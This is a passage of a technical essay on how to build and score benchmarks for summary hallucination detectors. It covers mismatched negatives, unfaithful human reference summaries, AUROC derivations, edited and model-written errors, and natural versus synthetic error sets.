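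Hallucinations score higher than faithful texts on both HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302) and WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066), with a wider gap on WikiBio, so the paper is wrong to say that the direction reverses there. Sinha uses the supposed reversal to argue that older models such as GPT-3 make errors that embeddings can detect, while newer models make more plausible errors that embeddings can't. WikiBio's false alarm rate of 50% is also imprecise. Only about 19 of its 238 texts are faithful, so the margin of error would be around 20 points either way even if the test included all of them. On *RAGTruth*, where the comparison is more direct, the false alarm rate was much the same for OpenAI's models (89%), Llama 2 (86%) and Mistral (88%).

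The judge's result is stronger, although it too comes from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for its 7% false alarm rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, and an appendix gives the rate as 11%. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini could separate many of HaluEval's faithful and hallucinated answers, but not that explicit reasoning was necessary, because the prompt limited the model to a one-word answer. A combination of two entailment models fell in between, catching 93% of hallucinations with a 57% false alarm rate, so the judge wasn't the only method with some success.

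On *RAGTruth*, the part of the experiment most relevant to summaries, the detector caught 94.5% of hallucinations but also flagged 87.7% of faithful responses, including 90% of faithful summaries, which is hardly better than chance. The test had only 65 faithful responses across all of *RAGTruth*'s tasks, but even a false positive rate of 77%, the lower end of the confidence interval, would be far too high for practical use. Sinha's similarity-based detector therefore seems poor at finding natural errors, though its perfect result on swapped answers came from a different task, with different documents and different faithful answers.

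### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

An experiment has to change only the negatives to show that easy negatives alone raise a score. Belikova and Rykov list conditions under which results from two benchmarks are directly comparable, including compatible definitions of hallucination, units of text, metrics and distributions of examples. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues standardized prompts, labelling and metrics across 17 datasets, but comparing those datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the tasks and documents differ along with the errors.

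The share of negatives also matters if the metric is F1. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge had an F1 of 0.825 on HaluEval and 0.617 on *RAGTruth*. F1 fell because hallucinations made up half of the HaluEval examples and only about 18% of the *RAGTruth* ones, which lowered precision. The judge's recall was similar on both, at 0.872 and 0.856, and its published precision and accuracy imply false alarm rates of about 24% and 20%. Its lower F1 is therefore not clear evidence that natural errors are harder. The fine-tuned classifier did get worse on *RAGTruth*. Its recall fell from 0.993 to 0.700, and its false alarm rate rose from about 0.1% to 9%.

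Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, came closer to a clean comparison. They built responses from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." For one kind of hallucination, they changed the number slightly. For another, they kept the response but placed it after a question on a different subject, much like a mismatched pair. The correct responses were the same for both kinds.

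The detectors were statistics computed from Llama 3.1 8B's internal states as it read the text. The hidden score measures how spread out the model's representations of the words are, and the attention score measures how much each word attends to itself. These are the AUROCs for the smallest changes to the number and for responses to the wrong question:

| Questions | Hidden score: wrong number | Hidden score: wrong question | Attention score: wrong number | Attention score: wrong question |
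|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Dates in history | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Counting words | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| All three together | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Across all three subjects combined, both detectors caught most responses that answered the wrong question but did little better than chance on responses with slightly wrong numbers. Because the template and the correct responses stayed the same, the kind of error is a much more convincing explanation for this gap than for Sinha's.

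For multiplication, however, the hidden score detected both kinds of error almost equally well. The pooled results for wrong numbers were poor partly because typical scores differed between subjects, so a correct answer on one could look more suspect than a wrong answer on another. To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compared each response's score with the scores of copies in which they had altered the number. The pooled AUROC for the smallest errors then rose to 0.96 for the hidden score and 0.89 for the attention score. The original scores contained the information needed to detect small errors but didn't isolate it.

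This experiment is limited evidence about summaries because the responses have no source document. It tests whether the model recognizes a wrong answer rather than whether a text supports a statement. Each response also quotes the question it answers, which makes a mismatch unusually obvious. Each figure in the table comes from whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the best result, so the values are somewhat too high, especially those near 0.5.

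In dialogue evaluation, *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) paired the same conversations with both suitable replies and unsuitable ones that annotators wrote using words from the conversation. The paper describes replies taken at random from other conversations as too easy to distinguish. In machine translation, *HalOmi* (2023) compared detectors on natural errors and on errors that researchers had provoked by disturbing the model, and found that conclusions from the provoked errors were unlikely to carry over to natural ones.

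*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether language models prefer a consistent summary to an inconsistent one. Several models did better when the inconsistent summary came from simple rule-based edits than when another model had written it, although BLOOM did about equally well on both with XSum articles. Neither kind of inconsistent summary was a random mismatch. Gabriel and colleagues tested both random mismatches and small errors in the same references, but they reported averages rather than AUROC.

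A clean test for summaries could combine these designs. It would start with documents whose summaries people had checked for faithfulness, since Gilhuly and Shahzad found that human-written references scored well below model summaries for consistency on an automated fact check. Each document would also be paired with another document's summary and with a copy of its own summary containing one small error. An editor would reword the faithful summary without changing its facts, so that a detector couldn't identify the error from signs of editing. A model could also summarize the same documents, and annotators could check those summaries for natural errors.

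The tester would use the same detector, prompt and threshold for all of these summaries and report AUROC and recall separately for each kind of negative. A user who knows roughly how often each kind occurs in a summarizer's output could then use those shares as the weights in the average to estimate how the detector would perform on that output.

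## Unfaithful human summaries in the faithful class

Most mismatch sets label every reference summary as faithful to its own document without anyone checking. That label is often wrong in the best-known news datasets.

### Why references contain unsupported details

The large news datasets take their summaries from text already on the web page. CNN/DailyMail joins the bullet points printed with each article, and XSum uses the article's first line. XL-Sum (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021), a collection of BBC articles in 44 languages, uses the bold paragraph near the top. In XSum and XL-Sum, the rest of the article becomes the document.

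Removing the opening also removes information. If a program split the Ghent item this way, the summary would report the vote, the cracks and the six-week closure, and the document would be only "Cyclists and pedestrians can still cross." Longer articles repeat most of the story but not every detail, since reporters usually give a full name or title once and then shorten it. One XL-Sum summary mentions "President-elect Joe Biden", but its article never includes "Joe". Another spells out NHS, but its article uses only the abbreviation. Gilhuly and Shahzad found missing information especially common in articles of under 100 words, such as routine police reports, and excluded those articles from their study.

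Journalists also draw on what they already know. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without stating that he holds it. A journalist would naturally write "President Obama", which is true but goes beyond the article.

### How common the problem is

Several teams have asked people to check reference summaries against their documents. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowdworkers rate 100 references from each of two datasets. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, collected ratings for 100 XL-Sum articles in each of 45 languages, counting two Chinese scripts separately.

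| References | Study | Unfaithful | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Zhang and colleagues | 16% | Average of three yes-or-no ratings |
| CNN/DailyMail | Hasan and colleagues | 24.57% | Either of two annotators found unsupported content |
| XL-Sum, English | Hasan and colleagues | 37.37% | Either of two annotators found unsupported content |
| XL-Sum, 45 languages | Aharoni and colleagues | 69% | Average of yes-or-no ratings |
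| XSum | Zhang and colleagues | 63% | Average of three yes-or-no ratings |
| XSum | Hasan and colleagues | 71.74% | Either of two annotators found unsupported content |
| XSum | Maynez and colleagues | 76.9% | All three annotators marked the same word |

The strictest counting rule produced the highest figure for XSum, so lenient counting can't explain why so many of its references appear unfaithful. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the four summarizers hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries, about as often as the journalists who wrote the references. Most of the journalists' unsupported content was information missing from the article, and only 7.4% of the references misrepresented something in it.

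Unfaithful references can also affect models that learn from them. When Zhang and colleagues showed an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 five XSum references as examples, the faithfulness of its summaries fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

An automated check also suggests that human-written reference summaries in English XL-Sum can be unfaithful. Gilhuly and Shahzad had GPT-3.5 list the facts in each summary and judge whether each was consistent with the article. On average, 68.6% of the facts in a reference summary passed, compared with 85.4% to 89.9% for seven automatic summarizers. These are shares of facts, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of summaries in the table.

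The judge, GPT-3.5, made many mistakes. When it checked the references' facts against the references themselves, only 93.9% passed, though all should have. TextRank scored only 0.879, even though its summaries are two sentences copied from the article. The references still scored 0.19 below TextRank, a large gap even for an unreliable judge, though GPT-3.5 may have made more mistakes on reworded text. It may also have favoured its own summaries, which received the highest score.

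### How a perfect judge can rank below a topic matcher

Suppose a share $e$ of the matched pairs is unfaithful, and no document supports the mismatched summary paired with it. A perfect yes-or-no judge gives 1 to every supported summary and 0 to every unsupported one. When a random matched pair is compared with a random mismatched pair, the matched pair is faithful with probability $1-e$, and it then scores higher. Otherwise both score 0, and the tie counts as half a win.

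$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{judge}} = (1-e) \times 1 + e \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{e}{2}$$

With the English XL-Sum figure, $e = 0.3737$, the perfect judge scores only 0.813.

Suppose a detector only measures whether the document and summary share a topic. An extra first name doesn't change the topic, and Hasan and colleagues' annotators found that 99.66% of the English summaries conveyed what the article was about. If the detector scores every matched pair above every mismatched one, its AUROC is 1.

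| Test | Perfect judge | Topic matcher |
|---|---|---|
| English XL-Sum references, matched against mismatched | 0.813 | 1.0 |
| Faithful summaries against copies with one wrong number | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The worse detector therefore ranks first on the mismatch set. The judge would score 0.877 on CNN/DailyMail if we use Hasan and colleagues' figure, and about 0.62 on XSum if we use Maynez and colleagues' figure.

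Unfaithful human summaries also distort other measures, such as the false alarm rate. On the XL-Sum set, the judge would correctly flag 37% of the examples labelled faithful, but the tester would record all of these as false alarms. A developer who adjusted the judge's prompt to lower that rate would lead it to accept unsupported details.

Research on learning from wrong labels offers a more general formula. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) relates the error measured with contaminated classes to the error with clean ones. When only the faithful class is contaminated, the relation becomes

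$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{e}{2}$$

The topic matcher scores above $1 - e/2$, the maximum this formula allows. This is possible because the formula assumes that mislabelled examples resemble the class they really belong to, an assumption set out in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). Unfaithful references are on topic, so they don't resemble mismatched summaries. A detector that scores well above 0.813 on the XL-Sum set must therefore be separating the two, either by topic or by how much of the summary the document supports.

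### When the penalty is smaller

The result depends on the judge answering only yes or no. Let $r$ be the probability that an unfaithful reference scores above a random mismatched summary, with ties counted as half. If faithful references still outrank all the mismatched summaries,

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-e) + e\,r$$

A yes-or-no judge has $r = 0.5$. A judge that reports the share of supported facts would give a high score to a reference with one unsupported first name and a score near zero to a summary of another story. Its $r$ would be close to 1, so the penalty would almost disappear. But a detector that scores contradictions below irrelevant text could have an $r$ below 0.5 for references that contradict their articles, and its penalty would then be larger than the yes-or-no judge's.

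The derivation also assumes that every mismatched summary is unsupported. If a share $a$ of them were supported, the perfect judge would have an AUROC of $1 - (e+a)/2$. Accidental matches are rare in a large, varied collection, so this hardly changes the result. The uncertainty in $e$ matters more, because Hasan and colleagues checked around 250 pairs per language. That gives a margin of about ±6 percentage points and puts the judge's AUROC between roughly 0.78 and 0.84.

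The largest uncertainty is what counts as faithful. Over 75% of the XL-Sum summaries with unsupported content had additions such as first names, job titles and spelled-out abbreviations. If that share holds for English and the judge accepts all such additions, $e$ falls below 0.094 and the judge's AUROC rises above 0.95.

### Background knowledge as a middle class

A tester could put these cases in a third class instead of forcing them into either of the two. VeriGray, a dataset by Ding and colleagues, has a class called Out-Dependent for sentences that need outside knowledge. In one example, the document mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gives the year as 2014. Annotators of an earlier dataset had all accepted this as consistent, but Ding and colleagues moved it to Out-Dependent because a reader has to know when the prize began.

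They score detectors in two ways. The first leaves out uncertain sentences. The second keeps every sentence and ranks the classes by faithfulness, from contradicted, through fabricated and Out-Dependent, to explicitly supported. A detector loses a point whenever it ranks a less faithful sentence above a more faithful one, and half a point for a tie. This extends AUROC to more than two classes.

Either method would suit a mismatch set. A judge with a "supported with outside knowledge" label could rank "President-elect Joe Biden" above the ferry summary without labeling it fully faithful. But current detectors may not apply this middle label well. All five general-purpose models that Ding and colleagues prompted as judges, including GPT-5, had trouble identifying Out-Dependent sentences.

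The class is also hard to apply to news references, because VeriGray's annotators could search the web and cite mainstream news sites. For a BBC reference, a search might find the original article, including the opening that the dataset removed. Almost any detail missing from the dataset's version, even the length of a bridge closure, would then count as outside knowledge. A tester should therefore count only general background as outside knowledge, not reports of the event itself.

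Detectors also can't treat plausible background as true. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and other entities in XSum summaries written by the model BART. Leaving aside entities that misused something in the article, 862 had no support there. Of these, 441 were true, such as the full name and title of "Mr Juncker", and the other 421 were false or impossible to verify. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true but didn't check them.

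### Repairing the faithful class

The easiest fix is to run an entailment model over the matched pairs and discard those it rejects. Aharoni and colleagues' filter kept 60% of the English XL-Sum training summaries but only 28% of the Punjabi ones, though they note that some rejections may be the model's mistakes. Losing data matters little with 300,000 English articles, but filtering cut the Scottish Gaelic set from 1,313 examples to 557.

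Filters also let unfaithful summaries through. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), a similar filter kept 60% of XSum's training set, but human raters judged only 23% to 37% of XSum references faithful. Even if the filter kept every faithful summary, 38% to 62% of the summaries it kept would be unfaithful, with a perfect yes-or-no judge's score falling from 0.81 to 0.69 as that share rises.

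Filtering can also favour some detectors. If the filter is one of the detectors being tested, all of its false alarms disappear from the set. Similar entailment models will probably benefit too, because the filter removes many of the faithful summaries that they tend to misclassify. The tester must also remove each rejected summary from the mismatched pairs to keep the classes balanced.

An unfaithful reference can be edited instead of discarded. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) does this for clinical text, mainly to improve training data. Filtering had halved a measure of hallucination in the trained model's summaries, from 36.8 to 18.4, but the summaries covered slightly less of the important content. Coverage doesn't matter in a detector test, so an editor could delete "Joe" from the Biden summary. The edited version should then appear in both classes.

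Human checking is more reliable, and only the matched pairs need it. To get 500 faithful pairs, a tester would have to check about 800 English XL-Sum pairs at the rate Hasan and colleagues reported, or nearly 2,200 XSum pairs at the rate Maynez and colleagues reported.

For XSum, commissioning new summaries may be easier. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 per article to summarize 100 articles, with three writers for each, or about $1,200 in total. The writers saw the full XSum articles, including the opening sentence. Raters gave a sample of the new summaries an average faithfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the original references. If 7% are unfaithful, a perfect yes-or-no judge scores 0.965. The writers reworded heavily and, in the sample the team analysed, never copied a whole sentence, so a detector still has to recognize a paraphrase. Summaries by a strong language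 model would be cheaper, and raters scored the best model in that study at 0.98, but these also need checking.

Sentences copied from the document are the safest faithful examples. *FEQA* (2020) notes that summaries made this way are largely faithful, though a pronoun can lose its meaning out of context. Putting the missing opening back into an XSum document has much the same effect, because the document then contains its summary word for word. Either method makes the faithful class so easy that a search for identical text would score almost perfectly. Copied sentences are more useful as a separate check for false alarms, since a detector that flags one as unfaithful is almost certainly wrong.

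## Harder negative sets and their own faults

Once the faithful examples are sound, a tester can look for negatives that are harder than random mismatches. Every summary in this table is unfaithful to the Ghent bridge item. The summaries run roughly from least to most like a faithful one, and the last column counts the words in each that also occur in the item.

| Negative | Example | Words found in the item |
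|---|---|---|
| Random mismatch, for comparison | A ferry strike has left 300 passengers stranded on Naxos. | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Summary from the same topic | Antwerp will repair two of its road tunnels next summer. | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Nearest neighbour's summary | Bruges will close a bridge to lorries for two weeks after engineers found rust. | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Foreign sentence inserted | Summary A, followed by the ferry sentence | 16 of 27 (59%) |
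| Single edited fact | Summary A with "eight weeks" instead of "six weeks" | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Model-written hallucination | Ghent will close a bridge to cars for six weeks after a lorry damaged two of its supports. | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Natural error | Engineers in Ghent voted to close the Meadow Bridge to cars for six weeks. | 14 of 14 (100%) |

Summary A scores 88%. A program that flagged everything below 85% would catch all of these except the natural error, which attributes the council's vote to the engineers and uses only words from the item. Many natural errors add new words, so this one is harder to catch than average.

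### Summaries of similar documents

For same-topic negatives, the tester shuffles the summaries within each subject, such as transport, instead of across the whole collection. This needs no extra annotation if the dataset already has subject labels. Every summary still appears once as a match and once as a mismatch, and these labels are nearly as reliable as for random mismatches, because two transport stories rarely describe the same event. But the mismatch can usually be detected from names alone. If a summary mentions Antwerp and is paired with an article about Ghent that doesn't, a program that only looks for unfamiliar names would catch it.

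The tester builds nearest-neighbour negatives by turning each document into an embedding, finding the most similar other document and borrowing its summary. The most similar document is often a second report of the same event, so wrong labels are more common here than with any other kind of reassignment. Someone has to read the closest pairs, or the tester has to exclude matches above some level of similarity.

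This method can also upset the balance between the labels. Suppose the Bruges story is the closest match for both the Ghent story and the Antwerp story. Its summary then appears twice as a hallucination and once as a faithful summary, while some other summary never appears as a hallucination. The tester can restore the balance by sorting the documents into similar pairs and swapping summaries within each pair. If one of the detectors uses the same embedding model as the search, the search will also pick the negatives that are hardest for that detector, which makes the comparison unfair to it.

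### Changing part of a faithful summary

Adding the ferry sentence to Summary A also takes no extra work, and the label is reliable as long as the sentence comes from an unrelated story. However, a detector can use the sudden change of subject as a shortcut, without checking the article. The altered summary is also longer. Adding a supported sentence to the faithful version evens out the lengths but doesn't remove the change of subject.

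Inserted sentences are still useful for testing detectors that average over sentences. If nine sentences score 0.98 and the inserted one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, which may be above the user's threshold. A tester can vary the summary's length to find how much correct text it takes to hide a false sentence.

Editing a single fact leaves a summary's subject and length almost unchanged. The best-known set of this kind is *BUMP* (2022), which has 889 pairs of summaries. Crowdworkers made each pair by introducing one error into a human-written summary of a CNN/DailyMail article, changing as little as possible. They had to produce a particular type of error, such as a wrong place or action, for 100 articles and could choose the type for another 100. At $0.50 each, the edits cost about $445, not counting qualification tests and the researchers' own checks.

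Those checks were necessary because 16% of the edits in the first group contained a different type of error from the one requested, and the team had to relabel them. One worker, asked to write that floods hit St Louis in a way that contradicted the article, produced "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". The sentence is hard to call false, since the article also says that storms pummelled the region. It is also ungrammatical, so a detector could reject it without using the article.

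The team measured how often each detector scored the edited summary below the original, and its AUROC over all summaries. These are some of the results for the 693 edits with a required error type. BARTScore measures the probability a summarization model assigns to the summary given the article. CoCo measures how much that probability depends on the relevant parts of the article, and Q² is a question-answering detector.

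| Detector | Edited version scored lower | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| CoCo | 90.8% | 0.56 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.72 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 0.64 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 0.57 |

BARTScore is the best at comparing two versions of one summary but mediocre at separating faithful summaries from unfaithful ones in general. A simple model shows why. Let $d$ be the average drop in score that an edit causes. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the difference between two versions of the same summary, and $v$ the standard deviation of the difference between a random original and a random edited summary. If both differences are normally distributed,

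$$P(\text{edited version scores lower}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{u}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{v}\right)$$

For BARTScore, these give $d/u \approx 1.40$ and $d/v \approx 0.26$, so $v$ is about 5.5 times $u$. Its score depends far more on which article and summary it receives than on whether the summary contains the error. For QAFactEval, $v$ is only about 1.75 times $u$. Someone could reasonably use BARTScore to choose between two summaries of the same article, but deciding whether to flag a single summary requires a good AUROC.

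Unfaithful references affect both columns. At the rate Hasan and colleagues found for CNN/DailyMail, about a quarter of the originals would already be unfaithful. A perfect yes-or-no judge would score those originals the same as their edited versions, so it would order only about 75% of pairs correctly, fewer than BARTScore does. Its AUROC would be about 0.88, as on mismatched pairs. The team argues that an edited summary is always less faithful than its original, which is true, but a yes-or-no judge can't show that difference when both are unfaithful.

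The hand-written errors in *BUMP* were harder to detect than errors made by summarization models from the same period. Most detectors had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 on a balanced set of model-written CNN/DailyMail summaries, while most results on *BUMP* were between 0.50 and 0.70. The model-written summaries could each contain several errors, which may explain part of the gap.

Crowdworkers who could choose their own errors sometimes wrote subtler ones than those given a required error type. One article on a burglary described an elevator shaft shared by several businesses. A worker with a required error type changed "communal elevator shaft" to "communal staircase", and nine of the twelve detectors lowered their scores. When a worker with free choice changed it to "private elevator shaft", only four detectors lowered theirs. The team picked this example to show the difference, and the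 overall results for the two groups are closer.

### How small the change should be

A smaller change makes a negative harder to detect but also makes its label less certain. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) studies this trade-off for training data. Its method, MFMA, hides some of the names and noun phrases in an article and its reference summary, and a model fills the gaps in the summary from what remains. Hiding more makes the result differ more from the original.

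In one example, an article reported that Tropical Storm Andrea was moving north at 6 mph and would change little in strength. With 40% of the article's key phrases hidden, the model restored almost the whole summary but misspelled the storm's name. Labelling that version as hallucinated would teach a classifier very little about facts. With 80% hidden, the model wrote that there would be "a significant increase in strength", which contradicts the article but is still about the storm. With everything hidden, the model had to guess from the rest of the summary.

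The classifiers learned best from negatives whose BERTScore against the original summary was about 0.8. Negatives with lower scores were too easy to be useful, and too many with higher scores were still faithful. The best version hid 60% of the phrases in the article and 80% of those in the summary. Its balanced accuracy averaged 73.9% on four sets of human-labelled CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 68.2% for FactCC and 62.8% for a classifier trained on negatives that a model had filled in without the article. On three XSum sets, it averaged 60.9%, about the same as FactCC's 61.2%.

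The 0.8 figure is specific to this dataset and to training. A test negative doesn't have to be easy to learn from, so it can be closer to the original if someone has checked that it is false.

Language models can now make such edits cheaply. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, asked models to name one phrase in a summary, supply a false replacement and explain the error. For comparison, they asked the models to rewrite the whole summary with an error in it. Two of the researchers judged the results by hand. They found that 49% of Claude 3 Opus's single-phrase edits were limited in scope, false and not trivial, compared with 32% of its full rewrites.

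The hand check also gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Among the single-phrase edits that were suitably limited, about 8% of Claude 3 Opus's and 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's did not make the summary false. If the final set of 2,121 edited summaries has a similar error rate, a perfect judge would be about 96% accurate. The filter that produced the final set removed edits that GPT-4 Turbo identified as changes to dates or numbers, or as simple reversals of meaning. This makes the test harder, but the test no longer covers wrong numbers, which summarizers do produce.

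None of the more than 20 models tested exceeded 74% accuracy. Half the summaries were consistent, so the false alarm rate can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of errors caught.

| Judge | Accuracy | Errors caught | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 53.7% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 72.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 72.8% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 87.2% | 80% |

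The first three judges have similar accuracy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed nearly half the errors and rarely raised a false alarm, while the other two caught far more errors but also raised far more false alarms. These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Thorat and colleagues also checked whether the judges' explanations identified the actual error. Claude 3 Opus caught 67% of the errors, but its score fell to 49% after allowing for wrong or incomplete explanations. In a sample of 350 faulty explanations from various models, 45% attributed the error to an unrelated part of the summary or document. An ordinary test counts a verdict as correct even when the explanation is wrong like this, so it is useful to ask the judge to locate the error whenever the tester knows where it is.

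Edited summaries lose one advantage of mismatched pairs, because the altered text appears only in the hallucinated class. Any trace of editing can therefore reveal the label. Changing the document avoids this. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, did so for dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, keeping the human-written response and altering the facts it was based on. A tester can go further and edit both texts:

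| | Summary with "six weeks" | Summary with "two weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Article with "six weeks" | Faithful | Hallucinated |
| Article with "two weeks" | Hallucinated | Faithful |

Each article and each summary now appears once under each label, so a detector that uses only the article or only the summary must score exactly 0.5. These are in effect mismatched pairs in which the wrong document differs from the right one by a single fact. If the article mentions the fact more than once, the editor has to change every mention. Word overlap is less informative when the wrong value already occurs elsewhere in the article, as "two" does in the Ghent item.

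### Hallucinations written on request

A tester can also ask a language model to write an entire false summary or answer. This costs little and can produce almost any type of error. But Chen and colleagues point out that the labels can be wrong, because the model may fail to include an error when asked and the supposedly clean text may contain one. Asking for errors can also change the length and style of the writing, as it did in HaluEval, where ChatGPT's false answers were several times longer than the true ones.

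Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that such cues explain much of the apparent progress in hallucination detection. Their text-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on a medical set. They define it as

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the correct one, and tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The formula measures how similar the two answers are, so it yields one number per question and doesn't say which answer is false. If both answers received that number, the two classes would have identical scores and the AUROC would be 0.5. If the program instead compared each answer with the correct one, the correct answer would always score 1, and the AUROC would be 1.0 unless some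 false answers used the same words. Neither reading produces the reported figures, and the paper doesn't explain how it scores a single answer.

The baseline needs the correct answer, which a detector in use does not have, so the 0.98 is weak evidence that the wording of one answer reveals its label. The differences in length are better evidence, because anyone can measure an answer's length from that answer alone.

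In a more convincing experiment, their probe DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. Using the model's answers changed the errors as well as the format, so the whole drop can't be attributed to shortcuts, but the first score was clearly a poor predictor of how well DRIFT detects the model's own mistakes.

They also report that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on *RAGTruth*, whose errors are natural. But their results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much the model's hidden states vary over ten sampled responses, 0.39 for a probe called PRISM, and no score for a method that requires paired answers. The other 19 fall between 0.46 and 0.57. If the test used only the 100 examples that the paper set aside from the 500, the margin of error is about ±0.12, so none of those 19 differs clearly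 from chance.

Most of these methods rely on a model's internal states or output probabilities. The prompted judge that Chen and colleagues tested did much better on *RAGTruth*'s question-answering part. Many of the errors there are therefore detectable, though most of the methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested missed them.

### Natural errors with human labels

Chen and colleagues conclude that any hallucination benchmark must use "organic" text, which a model wrote while doing its ordinary task, and labels that people have verified. Their strongest evidence for verified labels comes from relabelling their own test set, TRIVIA+. A judge with a few worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 against the human labels and 0.929 against labels from a language model. The language model's labels apparently came from the same judge without the worked examples, since the paper reports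 an accuracy of 74.9% for both the labels and that version of the judge. The higher F1 therefore mostly shows that the judge gave similar answers with and without the examples, including when it was wrong.

Human verification has limits too. The annotators of TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two of them agreed, so the team collected up to six labels per sentence. To find enough errors, it also chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the correct answer. This made the mixture of errors less natural, though the text itself remained natural. The detectors' AUROC changed by no more than 0.05 across different levels of overlap.

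Natural errors open a shortcut of their own when several models wrote the summaries. In *RAGTruth*, GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 6% of its news summaries and Mistral-7B in 65%. Suppose a test contains equal numbers from these two models, and a detector recognizes only who wrote each summary. Mistral-7B wrote 0.65/0.71, or 92%, of the hallucinated summaries, and GPT-3.5 wrote 0.94/1.29, or 73%, of the faithful ones. If the detector gives every GPT-3.5 summary the higher score,

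$$\text{AUROC} = 0.92 \times 0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.27 + 0.08 \times 0.73) \approx 0.82$$

without reading a single article. Calculating the AUROC separately for each model's summaries and then averaging removes this advantage. It also prevents a worse problem, in which the tester takes all the faithful examples from people and all the hallucinated ones from models.

### Whether synthetic errors can stand in for natural ones

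CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of Llama 2 13B, using either the model's natural errors or synthetic ones, and tested each probe on both kinds. For news summaries, the synthetic errors came from *BUMP*. The table gives F1 scores. The guessing column shows the F1 on natural errors of a random guesser that flags texts at a rate chosen to suit the data.

| Task | Natural to natural | Synthetic to natural | Guessing, natural | Natural to synthetic | Synthetic to synthetic |
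|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In every task, probes trained on synthetic errors did worse on natural errors than on synthetic ones, so testing them only on synthetic errors would have overestimated their performance on natural ones. Comparing F1 scores across tasks is misleading, though, because natural errors were much more common in some tasks than in others. On natural errors, the synthetic-trained probe for restaurant descriptions scored 0.71, the same as guessing, while the one for news scored 0.66, which was well above guessing for that task.

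The F1 of 0.17 is the oddest result, because flagging every summary in that test would have scored 0.67. The probe trained on natural errors must have missed nearly all the edited summaries. It had learned from text by a model, while people wrote the edited summaries, which could explain the misses, although transfer worked well on the other two synthetic sets, where people also wrote the responses. Different annotation rules may have contributed, as CH-Wang and colleagues suggest. A badly placed threshold could also produce such a low F1 even if the probe ranked the summaries fairly well.

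More recent evidence is more favorable to synthetic errors. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of scientific papers, counting a claim as a hallucination if the paper contradicts or doesn't support it. They had a language model insert errors into sentences from real reviews and trained detectors on the results. Two experts then read 1,161 unaltered conference reviews and found 20 with real mistakes by the human reviewers. A detector trained only on synthetic errors caught all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

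| Detector | Genuine errors caught | False alarm rate | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 of 20 | 22.1% | about 252 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 29.5% | about 337 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 0.3% | about 3 |

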